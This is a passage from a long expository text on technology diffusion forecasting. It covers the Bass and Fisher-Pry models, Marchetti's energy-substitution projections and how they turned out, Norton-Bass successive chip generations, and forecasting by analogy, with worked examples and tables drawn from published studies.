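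The theorem restricts forecasts less for ordinary household goods. If p is 0.03 and the market is one million, about 30,000 people buy unprompted in the first year, so the forecaster passes the limit almost at once. If estimates of m are still poor for such goods, it is probably because recessions, price changes, shortages and bad records make yearly sales much noisier than in the theorem. That kind of noise does not average out as the number of customers grows.

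### Estimates that drift

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured how the estimates change as data accumulate. They had noticed that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have bought by the last year in the data, whichever year that is. Fitted curves therefore tend to show growth as nearly over.

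Researchers re-estimated the Bass model for twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimates of the eventual number of adopters (m) rose by about 5%, those of the imitation coefficient (q) fell by 10% and those of the innovation coefficient (p) rose by 15%. They found shifts of about the same size in artificial data generated from a Bass model, where the theory was correct by construction. The estimates can therefore drift even when the market hasn't changed and the theory is right, because a short, noisy series contains too little information to separate three parameters.

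Van den Bulte and Lilien found that, in conditions typical of marketing, m can come out 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high. With all three errors, the forecast for the example of 10 million households peaks after 5.8 years instead of 6.2, with yearly sales of 1.09 million instead of 1.11 million. But the forecast market stops growing at 8 million households. The errors nearly cancel at the peak but not afterwards, which may be part of why the Bass model has a good reputation for predicting peaks and a poor one for long-range forecasts. They judged the errors large enough to make long-term uses of such models "problematic".

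Raising every early estimate of m would be a safe correction for the drift only if the drift always went the same way. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found opposite patterns depending on whether the adoption curve is skewed to the left or the right. This skew is hard to see until the curve is well advanced.

Bass accepted much of this. In a 1990 review, he, Mahajan and Muller warned that by the time there are enough observations for reliable estimates, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting. The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* state that estimates are stable only once the data include the sales peak, and by then a forecaster does not need the model.

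### The defence

Defenders of the model rely on its record with past products rather than on early estimates. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995) argue in *Diffusion of New Products* that the model describes a pattern that has recurred for many products and services, in many countries and varied circumstances. If so, a forecaster with no data on a new product still knows roughly what its curve will look like. Past products also supply likely values for p and q, although the section after next shows how much these values depend on which products the forecaster picks.

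Bayesian estimation is a formal way to use this knowledge. It starts from a probability distribution for each parameter (the prior) and revises it as sales figures come in. Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, apply it to privately owned battery-electric cars in Germany, for motor insurers who need to know how many such cars they will cover. They note that all the usual ways of fitting a Bass model are unreliable early on. Their method draws many combinations of p, q, m and a noise level from the prior, or from the revised distribution once sales data are available, and simulates an adoption path from each, which gives the insurer a range of possible paths instead of a single forecast.

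A forecast with a range of ceilings represents the uncertainty better than a single curve. It also fits well with Baek and colleagues' point that outside information about the size of the market can overcome the limit they found. But it doesn't make the early data more informative about the ceiling, m. In the first years, the range mostly reflects the forecaster's own assumptions. Maier and Scherer recommend expert judgment where there are no suitable past products, and say that the influence of a poor judgment will fade as sales data arrive. The influence does fade, but for the ceiling this may take until sales are near their peak.

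The other line of defence concerns price. It seems odd that a model with no prices in it should fit the sales of goods whose prices fell so much. The generalized Bass model of 1994, which Langrené and colleagues include in their survey, offers an answer. It multiplies the hazard by a term x(t):

f/(1 − F) = (p + qF) x(t)

Here x(t) depends on the percentage change in price, and possibly on advertising or other variables. In a simple version, x = 1 + β × (yearly percentage change in price), where β is negative, so a falling price makes x larger than 1. The derivation is the same as before, except that the running total of x replaces t. In this model, falling prices make adoption move faster along the same curve.

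Suppose β is −2 and the price falls by 10% every year. Then x is always 1.2, and sales follow an ordinary Bass curve with p = 0.036 and q = 0.456, which peaks after 5.2 years instead of 6.2. The plain model would give an excellent fit to those sales, with no sign that price was involved. It therefore works as long as prices keep changing at the same rate, but its forecasts go wrong when that trend breaks. The generalized model can handle such a break if someone can predict prices.

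In the generalized model, a price cut brings purchases forward but doesn't change m, the total number of eventual buyers. With β at −2, a permanent 30% cut moves the whole curve about eight and a half months earlier. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in colour television. Time magazine considered the high price undoubtedly the biggest reason for the slump of 1967, and it reported that Philco-Ford, which offered a set for $299, sold 65% more in the first half of that year than in the same months of 1966. Some of those buyers may have been about to buy a more expensive set. Others presumably could not afford one, so they were in the market only because of the lower price, as in LaPadula's model and the threshold explanation generally.

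When Van den Bulte and Lilien added terms for influences that the basic model leaves out, the estimates for six innovations drifted more as data arrived, because the same few observations had to determine more parameters.

### A test on rooftop solar panels

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (Souyris, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares the Bass model with models that include prices, neighbours or both. It uses household records from Austin, Texas, where 2,724 of the roughly 42,000 households for whom solar panels made sense had installed them by 2013. The study estimates each model on 33 quarters, from the start of 2004 to early 2012, and predicts the number of new adopters in each of the next five quarters.

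| Model | What it uses | Average error per quarter (households) |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | Total adoptions only | 106 |
| Household choice, no looking ahead | Costs, savings, neighbours | 78 |
| Household choice, expects cost changes only | Costs, savings, neighbours | 48 |
| Hazard model for individual households | Costs, savings, neighbours, house and area | 41 |
| Household choice, looks ahead fully | Costs, savings, neighbours, expected changes in both | 32 |

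In the best model, each household compares installing panels now with waiting. The value of installing depends on the electricity bill credits the panels would earn, the cost after rebates and tax credits, and the number of homes within a mile that already have panels. If the household waits, panels may get cheaper, but the rebate may shrink. Households also differ in ways the researchers cannot observe, such as their attitude to renewable energy.

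This gives some support to both explanations of the S-curve. Among the twelve versions of the household model that Souyris and colleagues compare, those that included neighbours had errors of 32 to 49 households a quarter, compared with 68 to 86 for those that didn't. Money also mattered, especially to owners of expensive homes. About 21% of eligible homes worth over $300,000 had panels by 2013, compared with 3% of cheaper ones. A Bass curve fitted to the total uses none of this information, and with adoption at about 6% of eligible households, it was still too early for the total to give much information about the ceiling.

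Souyris and colleagues chose their best model because it had the lowest error on those same five quarters, so 32 probably makes its advantage over the Bass model look too large. They tried 30 versions of their own model, while a Bass model fitted to one series offers no comparable choice. Still, even the worst of the twelve versions had a smaller error than the Bass model. They also did not compare the models with a simple rule, such as repeating the latest quarter's installations, so the test doesn't show whether the Bass model would have beaten one.

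## Detergents, synthetic fibres and energy sources

The Bass model forecasts the number of buyers. A steel company deciding whether to replace its furnaces instead needs to know what share of the industry's steel will come from the new type of furnace in ten years. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, gave forecasters a way to estimate this share with only two numbers. They tried the model on products as different as detergents, synthetic fibres and house paint.

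### Seventeen substitutions on one line

Fisher and Pry treated a technical advance as a contest between two ways of meeting the same need. They assumed that once the new method has won a few percent of the market, it will go on to take all of it. They also assumed that the percentage growth of its share, f, is proportional to the share the old method still holds:

(1/f) df/dt = b(1 − f)

A method with 2% of the market therefore grows by almost b a year, and one with 80% by a fifth of b. Moving everything that involves f to one side gives df/[f(1 − f)] = b dt. The left side integrates to ln[f/(1 − f)], so

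f/(1 − f) = exp(b(t − t0))

This is the logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100%. The ratio of new to old rises 81-fold, from 1/9 when the new technology has 10% of the market to 9 when it has 90%, so the takeover time is ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b.

Fisher and Pry then measured time in units of each product's own takeover. If T = 2(t − t0)/(takeover time), the formula becomes

f/(1 − f) = 9^T

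Every substitution now reaches 10% at T = −1, 50% at T = 0 and 90% at T = 1, however long it took in years. On a logarithmic scale the points from all seventeen cases fell close to one straight line. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, lists the takeover times and midpoints, including these:

| New method / old method | Takeover time (years) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
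| Electric-arc / open-hearth furnaces (speciality steel) | 47 | 1947 |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Synthetic / natural tyre fibres | 17.5 | 1948 |
| Plastic / metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |

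Substitution took between 47 and 58 years for synthetic fibres, artificial leather and margarine. It was fastest for detergents, at under 10.5 years in both the United States and Japan. Rubber deviated most from the line because a large effort during the Second World War pushed synthetic rubber ahead of its curve.

The single line is evidence only about the shape of the curves, because rescaling removes each product's speed and midpoint, the two numbers a forecaster needs. Takeover times differ widely, even within one industry. Open-hearth furnaces took 42 years to displace the Bessemer process, and basic-oxygen furnaces displaced the open hearth four times as fast. A forecast made in 1960 from the earlier steel curve would have badly overestimated how long the later takeover would last.

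### A forecast from two observations

If a new detergent has 3% of the market in year 0 and 6% in year 2, the ratio of its share to the old product's rises from 3/97 to 6/94. The natural logarithm of that ratio rises from −3.48 to −2.75, or 0.36 a year. At that rate, the detergent will take 12 years to grow from 10% to 90% of the market, and will reach half the market 7.6 years after year 2.

If the second survey had found 5%, the speed would be 0.27, the takeover would last more than 16 years, and the midpoint would come in year 13. The detergent's forecast market share in year 8 would fall from 36% to 21%, because the method is very sensitive to small errors when shares are low.

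Neither forecast has to estimate a ceiling, because Fisher and Pry assume that substitution always runs to 100%. Early sales of colour television, by contrast, could not show where ownership would stop. Assuming full substitution requires the job to stay the same while the two methods compete for it, which may not hold for AI and paid work, as a later section discusses. It also requires that no third method takes share from both, and that the new method ends up better for practically every user. According to Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, Fisher and Pry warned that the last condition could fail because "locked" segments of a market might keep a substitution from finishing.

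### The 1971 curves and later history

Every new method in the table except plastic in cars had passed its midpoint before Fisher and Pry's paper appeared, so the curves mostly described what had already happened. On the fitted curve for cars, plastic had about 5% of the market in 1970 and would reach half by 1981 and 90% by 1989. But carmakers still build most car bodies from steel and aluminium.

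Some substitutions that were much further along also stalled or reversed. The model predicted that synthetic rubber would reach 90% in about 1985, but tyre makers still use natural rubber in large amounts, especially for trucks and aircraft. Synthetic fibres were well past 10% by 1971, so a takeover of at most 58 years should be almost over by now. They make up only about two thirds of the world's fibre, and cotton has most of the rest. Americans ate far more margarine than butter in 1971, and the model predicted that butter would dwindle to almost nothing, but butter regained its lead in the 2000s.

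Steel followed the forecast more closely. American steelmakers closed their last open-hearth furnaces in the early 1990s, as the model implied. However, they now make most of their steel in electric-arc furnaces, which melt scrap, so the basic-oxygen furnace beat its old rival and then lost much of the market to another one. (Memory chips, in the next section, are a more orderly case of new generations displacing one another.)

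### Why a share might follow the curve

Fisher and Pry's model describes a pattern without explaining it. Peterka tried to explain it from the producers' side. He assumed that an established technology has to pay for its own growth, so all sales revenue left after operating costs goes into new capacity. If p is the price of a unit of output, c the cost of producing it and a the investment needed for one more unit of yearly capacity, then capacity grows at a rate of (p − c)/a.

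When the old and new technologies need the same investment, the logarithm of the ratio between them grows at the difference between their two rates:

b = (p − c_new)/a − (p − c_old)/a = (c_old − c_new)/a

The price cancels out of the formula. That would explain why booms and slumps disturb market shares much less than total output. The formula also gives a reason why takeover times vary. If capacity costs $10 per unit of yearly output and the new method saves $1 a unit, b is 0.1 and the takeover lasts 44 years. With a saving of $4 a unit, it lasts 11 years. This account does not depend on users copying one another or crossing a threshold.

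Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, pointed out that Peterka's equation predicts exponential growth even for an uneconomic technology in a capital-intensive industry, because the price there is above the operating cost of practically every technology. He thought the assumption that an industry finances all its own growth fairly described a centrally planned economy, but in a market economy money flows in and out according to profit. He derived a market version with the same mathematical form, but called its underlying principle "entirely arbitrary". The theory therefore gives a forecaster little assurance that a curve will continue.

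Robinson's *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution, and Technological Change* (1980) better explains why some substitutions stop early or never get going. In its model, two production systems compete, and each gets cheaper as its total past output grows. The newcomer has produced less, so its costs fall faster, and its lower prices bring it a larger market and more experience. This produces an S-curve only if the newcomer's initial costs are low enough for it to survive. If its first units cost ten times as much as the old product, it loses money and cannot raise the investment it needs to reduce its costs. Plastics got through this early stage by replacing expensive materials such as whalebone and tortoiseshell before competing with glass and metal.

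Substitution also depends on the costs at which the old and new methods stop improving. Computers became several orders of magnitude cheaper than clerks with pencils, and the old method vanished. Robinson guessed that fruit-picking machines would end up costing about as much as hand picking, and growers had adopted them slowly and only where wages were high. The ceiling on their adoption depends on local wages, and a Fisher-Pry curve fitted to the early data would miss it. Robinson also warned that models of two competing technologies mislead when the technologies help each other, as paved roads helped cars.

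### Energy sources as rivals

The model's best-known application was to energy. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975), Cesare Marchetti of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis treated coal, oil and gas as competing products, "like different brands of soap". Energy markets usually have more than two large competitors, so he added a rule to the Fisher-Pry equation. All sources follow logistic curves except the oldest one still growing, which gets the remaining share.

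Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, worked this out in full and applied it to about 300 cases. Each source first rises logistically, then saturates, then declines logistically. Only one source saturates at a time. If f_j is its share, then

f_j(t) = 1 − (sum of all the other shares)

Suppose coal has 40% of a market and its log-odds are falling by 0.05 a year, while gas has 10% and its log-odds are rising by 0.05 a year. Oil is the saturating source.

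| Year | Coal | Gas | Oil (the remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| 20 | 20% | 23% | 57% |
| 30 | 13% | 33% | 54% |
| 40 | 8% | 45% | 47% |

Oil peaks around year 20, although nobody has fitted a curve to it. It peaks when gas starts to gain more each year than coal loses.

The model also needs a date when the saturating source begins its logistic decline. Marchetti and Nakicenovic took the log-odds of its share, which curve downwards during saturation, and found the point where the curvature was smallest relative to the slope. From there they extended the line straight down and calculated the next-oldest source's share as the remainder. They chose this test because it worked for several past substitutions.

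The model fit world data from 1860 very closely. A new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, which corresponds to a speed of 0.046 and a takeover time of about 96 years. Wars, depressions and price shocks did not seem to change the trend lines. "It is as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock," they wrote. They argued that in West Germany, data up to 1965 would have been enough to predict that oil's share would peak around 1973, so the oil crisis could not have been the cause.

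Marchetti and Nakicenovic also ran an out-of-sample test. Using only figures from 1900 to 1920, they projected energy market shares for the next 50 years, which included a depression and a world war. The projections stayed close to the actual shares, except for natural gas, which had only 2% of the market in 1920 and was about seven percentage points off at the end. This is an impressive result, and the test covers a much longer period than any in the earlier sections. But because they settled the saturation rule after looking at later data, it isn't quite a forecast that someone could have made in 1920.

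### What became of coal, gas and nuclear power

The projections contradicted most forecasts of the 1970s. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected the world to abandon coal fairly quickly and gas to dominate for the next 50 years.

| Source | Projection in 1979 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Fairly rapid phase-out | 27% of the world's energy in 1973, 29% in 2008 |
| Oil | Decline after its peak | 48% in 1973, under 37% in 2008 |
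| Natural gas | Largest source for decades | About 25% in 2022 |
| Nuclear | 6% in 2000 (10% in a faster case), then rising | Close to 6% in 2000, about 4% in 2022 |
| Solar, geothermal, fusion | Negligible until about 2030 | Solar about 2% in 2022, no fusion power |

The coal and oil figures come from Energy Skeptic's *A transition from fossil fuels to renewables could take a century*. Those for 2022 are Modis's estimates, extrapolated from data ending in 2020. Modis, who supports logistic forecasting, plotted the newer data over Marchetti's 1987 version of the graph. Coal and gas had begun to diverge from their lines in the mid-1960s, and the gap grew over time. Only oil roughly followed its line, but it too had diverged for the last fifteen years. Modis concluded that the old model is "unquestionably no longer valid".

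Some national projections were further off. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that oil would virtually disappear as an energy source in West Germany, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands by 2000. They were surprised enough to ask what cars would run on. All four still depended heavily on oil in 2000.

The coal forecast failed because Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that an energy source in decline keeps declining at a steady rate, whatever its competitors do. When they later tried faster and slower growth for nuclear power, the fuels already in decline were unaffected. They called this "very refreshing, if unexpected", but it followed from their own assumption. The same assumption prevents the model from showing a recovery in coal, whose share started to rise again in 2001.

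The nuclear projection was better than its reputation. Nuclear power had 1% of the world market in the early 1970s and about 2% in 1977. With 1972 as the first date, the arithmetic used for the detergent gives a speed of 0.14 and a nuclear share of 34% in 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic distrusted such early growth because they had noticed that new sources often rise quickly on outside money, then slow down at 2 or 3% of the market, when they have to cover their own costs. So they gave nuclear power a speed close to that of coal, oil and gas. A speed of 0.046 from 2% in 1977 gives 5.5% in 2000, and they settled on 6% after looking at the power stations governments were planning.

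That forecast was close to the truth, but the US Atomic Energy Commission's was not. In 1974 it forecast that the country would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. The actual figure was 81.5 gigawatts, according to Smil's *Energy at the Crossroads* (2006). Borrowing a speed from older technologies gave a more accurate forecast than either the official one or an extrapolation of nuclear power's own early growth. The method failed later. At the same speed, nuclear power would have had about 15% of the market by 2022, but its share had fallen to 4%. The borrowed curve could show how fast the share would rise if it kept rising, but not that it would stop.

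### Smil's criticism and the defence

The energy historian Vaclav Smil disputed Marchetti's conclusion that nobody can influence the system. As Modis quotes him, Smil wrote in 2000 that "after 1973, many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale". These forces would include oil prices, government policy and the nuclear industry's troubles. Events after 1973 can't be the whole explanation, because coal and gas began to deviate from their old lines in the mid-1960s. But the later deviations were too large and lasted too long to fit the idea, which supporters continued to hold for years, that the market always returns to those lines.

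However, Smil agrees with Marchetti that energy transitions are slow. He argues that a new energy source needs many decades to reach even 15 or 20% of its market, because of the investment in the old system. Natural gas first exceeded 25% of the world's fossil energy just before 2000, after some 130 years, according to Energy Skeptic's *Vaclav Smil on why there will be no energy transition*. So the 1979 study was probably right that new energy sources replace old ones slowly, and wrong that each replacement would finish.

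Another objection is that no substitution took place. Fressoz's *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil* describes the history of energy as accumulation and points out that wood produced twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024. The Breakthrough Institute's *Has There Really Never Been An Energy Transition?* replies that this confuses amounts with shares. Traditional biomass, mostly wood, supplied virtually all of the world's energy in 1800, just over half in 1900 and about 5% today. The Fisher-Pry model predicts only shares, so growing consumption of wood doesn't refute it.

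Even measured by market share, wood has declined more slowly than coal, oil and gas rose. At their pace, its share would have fallen from half in the late 1890s to less than 1% by 2005. Smil puts the share of wood, charcoal and crop residues at about 10%, twice the Breakthrough Institute's figure, and says that the amount people burned roughly doubled during the twentieth century. Billions of people who cook with wood have no affordable alternative, which makes them a "locked" segment of the kind Fisher and Pry had in mind.

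Modis offers the most serious defence of the method. He argues that the model broke down because it divided the market into the wrong categories. When he combined coal with oil, and wind with solar, geothermal and biomass, the shares from 1965 to 2020 mostly fell on straight lines again, with nuclear power joining them after 2012. He groups coal with oil because both pollute heavily and people are moving away from pollution. The new model forecasts that in 2050 coal and oil together will supply about 30% of the world's energy, gas 31% and solar alone 26%.

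Modis chose the groups after seeing where the old lines had failed. Devezas and colleagues, whose work he describes, had earlier grouped oil with gas because the two share geology, drilling methods and pipelines, but this restored the fit only up to the mid-1970s. Both groupings are sensible, yet they give different results, and the model gives no rule for choosing between them in advance. Modis also based his forecast lines for nuclear power and for coal plus oil only on the years 2012 to 2020, a much shorter record than the one that misled Marchetti. He attributes departures from a logistic path to wars, bad government decisions or major breakthroughs, an explanation that is hard to test because almost any departure can be matched with one of those.

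## Memory chips and satellite television

In the 1970s and 1980s, a new generation of memory chips displaced the last every few years, whereas coal, oil and gas had taken decades to displace one another. Memory chips hold the data a computer is working on, and each generation typically stored four times as much as the one before. A chipmaker planning a factory needed to know how fast the next chip would take sales from the current one and how many new uses it would find. The Fisher-Pry model addresses the first question but leaves out the size of the market. The Bass model includes market size but not a successor product. Norton and Bass (1987) combined the two models in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*.

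### Two generations of chips

In the combined model each generation follows a Bass curve, F, measured from its own launch. Customers keep buying chips year after year, so yearly sales rise with the share of customers who have adopted, and do not fall off as sales of televisions do. Let the second chip go on sale τ years after the first. M1 is the yearly sales that the first chip would eventually reach if nothing replaced it, and M2 is the additional yearly sales that the second chip makes possible. Each is a number of customers multiplied by the units a customer buys in a year. Sales of the two chips are then

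S1(t) = M1 F(t) [1 − F(t − τ)]

S2(t) = F(t − τ) [M2 + M1 F(t)]

Until the second chip is launched, F(t − τ) is zero and the first chip has the whole market. After the launch, it is the fraction of the first chip's customers who have switched to the second. The term for these customers is subtracted from the first chip's sales equation and added to the second's, so total sales are M1 F(t) + M2 F(t − τ) however fast people switch.

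Suppose M1 is 100 million chips a year, M2 is 150 million, the second chip arrives in year 4, and both chips have p = 0.03 and q = 0.38.

| Year | First chip (millions sold) | Second chip (millions sold) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 16 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 46 | 102 |
| 12 | 32 | 157 |
| 14 | 18 | 200 |

Sales of the first chip keep growing for about four years after its replacement appears, because it gains new customers faster than it loses old ones.

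Norton and Bass assumed that p and q stay the same from one generation to the next and that only the market grows. This is plausible for chips, since much the same computer makers buy every generation. It also makes the model useful for forecasting, because once p and q are known from the first chip, a single year's sales of the second are enough to calculate M2. Two years after launch, a chip with these coefficients has reached 8.5% of its potential. If the second chip is then selling 16.5 million a year, its potential is 16.5/0.085, or about 194 million. The first chip's customers account for 44 million of that, which leaves 150 million for M2. Forecasters could not do this with early sales of colour television, because they had to estimate both the speed of adoption and the ceiling from the same few numbers.

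The curves tracked the rise and fall of successive chips well. Norton and Bass also tested the model out of sample by fitting it to part of the record and projecting shipments for the later periods. But the model cannot predict when an unreleased chip will launch or how much it will expand the market, and a factory planner would want to know both.

Langrené and colleagues report that Bass himself, with Portia Bass, criticised the Norton–Bass model in 2001 for combining first and repeat purchases, which makes it hard to see how many customers a generation has. *Modelling successive generations for products-in-use and number of products sold*, which includes memory chips in its test data, argues that the model's equations really describe the number of products in use. *A Population-Growth Model for Multiple Generations of Technology Products* found that, for sales of Intel's high-end desktop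 processors, a model that included each processor's performance was better suited than the Norton–Bass model to forecasts made months or years ahead. A chipmaker often knows its next chip's performance before launch, so it can use that model before it has any sales data.

### Do p and q stay constant?

In 1997, Islam and Meade generalized the model to let the coefficients change between generations, and found that imitation tended to be faster in later generations. Most other studies of successive generations have found little change, but studies of unrelated products do find that diffusion has sped up. Peres, Muller and Mahajan call this a paradox in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (2010). They cite Van den Bulte's analysis of 31 kinds of household and electronic goods, in which diffusion became about 2% faster each year between 1946 and 1980. At that rate, diffusion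 would be almost 50% faster after twenty years, and a takeover that once took ten years would take under seven.

Peres and Muller, working with Stefan Stremersch, offered a resolution. They compared generations in twelve product categories and found that the growth parameters stayed constant, but takeoff, the point where slow early sales turn into rapid growth, came sooner in each new generation. The cause was the passage of time, since products launched later took off sooner whether or not they had a predecessor.

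This supports the Norton-Bass assumption, but it can mislead anyone who uses the assumption early. Suppose that the second chip in the example has the same p and q as the first but takes off a year sooner, so that after two years it has reached the stage the first reached after three. It would then be selling 29 million a year. A forecaster who put that figure into the calculation above would estimate M2 at almost 300 million, twice the true figure.

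Customers for a new generation also differ in what they owned before. Peres and colleagues point out that some early buyers of MP3 players had owned cassette players but never adopted compact discs. The model omits these buyers because everyone who upgrades in it does so from the generation just before.

### DirecTV's forecast

Forecasters of a new chip generation can learn from the previous one, but the American company DirecTV had no earlier version to learn from when it was preparing to sell satellite television. In *DIRECTV*, Bass and colleagues (2001) describe the subscriber forecast they made in 1992, two years before sales began.

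The team used a survey of potential customers' buying intentions to help set the size of the market, m. For p and q they relied on what they called guessing by analogy, which means fitting the Bass model to an older product and assuming that the new one will follow the same curve. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) reports that the team asked managers whether subscriptions would behave more like sales of colour television sets in the 1960s or cable television subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable.

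People don't always buy what they tell a survey they will buy, so forecasters usually discount the answers. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, mention weights of 0.96 for people in the group most likely to buy and 0.36 for those in the next. If 10% of households were in the first group and 20% in the second, the forecast share of buyers would be 16.8% rather than 30%. Researchers get such weights by comparing people's answers about earlier products with what they later bought, so the survey half of the forecast also depends on analogy. Surveys are also a problem for products that spread by imitation, because people who wait to hear from their friends can't yet know what they will decide.

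Bass and colleagues judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999. They made it before anyone had subscribed, so it is stronger evidence for the Bass model than most. But it covers one product and five yearly figures, and a company has more reason to let researchers publish a successful forecast than a failed one.

Forecasts based on other products can show how much the choice of cable mattered. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, fitted the Bass model to 32 American household goods. Their list does not include cable, but it has several other products that a manager might have thought similar to satellite television. Putting each product's coefficients into the formula for F gives a forecast of the share of eventual buyers who will have bought by a given time.

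| Product used as the analogy | p | q | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour television | 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 9% |
| CD player | 0.0017 | 0.36 | 2% | 14% |
| Video recorder | 0.0022 | 0.36 | 3% | 18% |
| Black-and-white television | 0.0057 | 0.15 | 4% | 12% |
| Video games | 0.0198 | 0.31 | 20% | 60% |

With an eventual market of 20 million households, these analogies give anywhere from 80,000 to four million subscribers after five years. The colour television figure is so low because Kohli and colleagues measure from 1954, which includes the slow early years. Measuring from the early 1960s would give a much faster curve for the same product.

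*Forecasting the penetration of a new product* uses black-and-white television as prior information for a forecast of colour sets. In the table, however, black-and-white television's imitation coefficient is less than a quarter of colour television's. The two products did much the same thing in the same homes, but black-and-white sets arrived when there were few programmes of any kind, while colour sets arrived when most homes already had a working television.

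### The average product

A forecaster can use the average coefficients of many older products instead of picking one product. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, gathered 213 published applications from 15 articles. The average p was 0.03 and the average q was 0.38, the values used for the examples in this section and for household goods. Each application is a fitted curve, and several researchers had fitted curves to the same data, so the 213 applications cover fewer than 213 products. Sultan and colleagues examined what difference this overlap made and related the coefficients to the type of innovation, the country, the version of the model and the estimation method.

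Other collections give different averages. Bass's original eleven durables averaged 0.017 for p and 0.33 for q, and the 32 products of Kohli and colleagues averaged 0.0076 and 0.28. Among those 32, p runs from 0.00002 for dishwashers to 0.097 for electric carving knives, a range of almost 5,000 to one, and q runs from 0.05 for fluorescent lamps to 0.67 for food processors.

The mean of p is particularly misleading because two products, electric knives and trash compactors, account for almost three fifths of the sum of the 32 values. Both sold quickly and peaked within three years. The median is only 0.0015, a fifth of the mean, and 24 of the 32 products lie below the mean.

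With the average coefficients, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, forecast sales peak after 6.2 years. The products in Kohli and colleagues' study that had already peaked took an average of 19.6 years from launch to do so. Part of the difference arises because the sales data for many of the older appliances begin years after their launch. But a company that treated the average coefficients as typical would still expect its sales to peak far too soon.

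All these averages also come from successful products. Kohli and colleagues left out products that failed, reasoning that managers assume success and want to know what it would look like. Failed products usually have too short a sales record to give usable estimates of p and q, so they drop out of other collections even when nobody decides to exclude them.

Kohli and colleagues studied incubation time, a predictor available before sales begin. It is the gap between a product's last patent before launch and its first substantial sales, and it averaged about eight years. Products with longer incubation times tended to have a lower p (a correlation of −0.41) and a later peak (0.68). Adding incubation time significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life. The measure is rough because both dates are uncertain, but it comes from the new product itself rather than a similar one.

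### How well analogies forecast

Until recently, researchers had hardly tested forecasting by analogy. Goodwin and colleagues found that one earlier study had checked its forecasts against two data points and another against none. For their own test, they used American sales of consumer electronics. They estimated p and q for 23 products launched before 1995, using only sales up to that year. They then used those values to forecast the yearly sales of 21 products launched later, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, which gave them 210 yearly figures to check. They measured the average error as a percentage of each product's average yearly sales.

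| How the forecaster got p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the new product's own sales, in hindsight | 14% |
| Best of the 23 older products, chosen in hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Regression on product features | 54% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
| One older product picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

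The first row shows that most of the error comes from guessing the coefficients, and little from the Bass curve itself. Goodwin and colleagues scored similarity on thirteen features, such as whether the product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to afford it. Using the single most similar product was not significantly better than using one drawn at random. Averaging across several products helped more than choosing them carefully. The error fell quickly as the number of randomly chosen products rose from one to five or six, and hardly at all after that.

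An error of about 50% is close to what companies get with other methods. A 1967 study of 16 firms, which Goodwin and colleagues cite, found an average error of 49% in forecasts for new consumer products. But the analogy forecasts had a large advantage, because Goodwin and colleagues gave every method the right market size, m, which they estimated from the new products' full sales records. A real forecaster would have to guess m.

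The regression forecasts based on older products underestimated q by 0.26 on average, partly because q tended to be higher for the newer products. With p at 0.03, raising q from 0.38 to 0.64 moves the sales peak from 6.2 years to 4.6 and makes it almost 60% higher, so a factory built for the slower curve would be much too small. The newer products had short sales records, which tend to push estimates of q up, but Goodwin and colleagues allowed for this and still found an increase.

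They suggest two causes. Word of mouth may travel faster on the internet, or prices of recent electronics may have fallen faster. The second cause is part of the threshold explanation. If it is right, a q borrowed from an older product reflects how fast that product's price fell, and the analogy would work only if the new product gets cheaper at about the same rate. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues propose estimating how fast q has risen and adjusting the values from older products accordingly, though they knew of nobody who had tried it.

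Choosing analogies from the same industry may not help much either. Goodwin and colleagues compared published coefficients for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After controlling for launch date, market size and the length of the record, they found no significant differences in p or q between the groups. Kohli and colleagues found a higher average q for electronics (0.34) than for housewares and large appliances (both about 0.24), but the electronics were also launched later on average, so the difference could be another effect of time.

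The choice of analogy is also open to human error. The 2014 review warns that managers tend to pick products that are recent, easy to recall or only superficially similar, and that the first analogy proposed keeps influencing them after better ones turn up. The review still favors a formal model over unaided judgment, because people are poor at drawing curves in which growth speeds up and then slows down. Averaging over several older products leaves less room for these errors than choosing one, as DirecTV's managers did.

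### Pooled estimation

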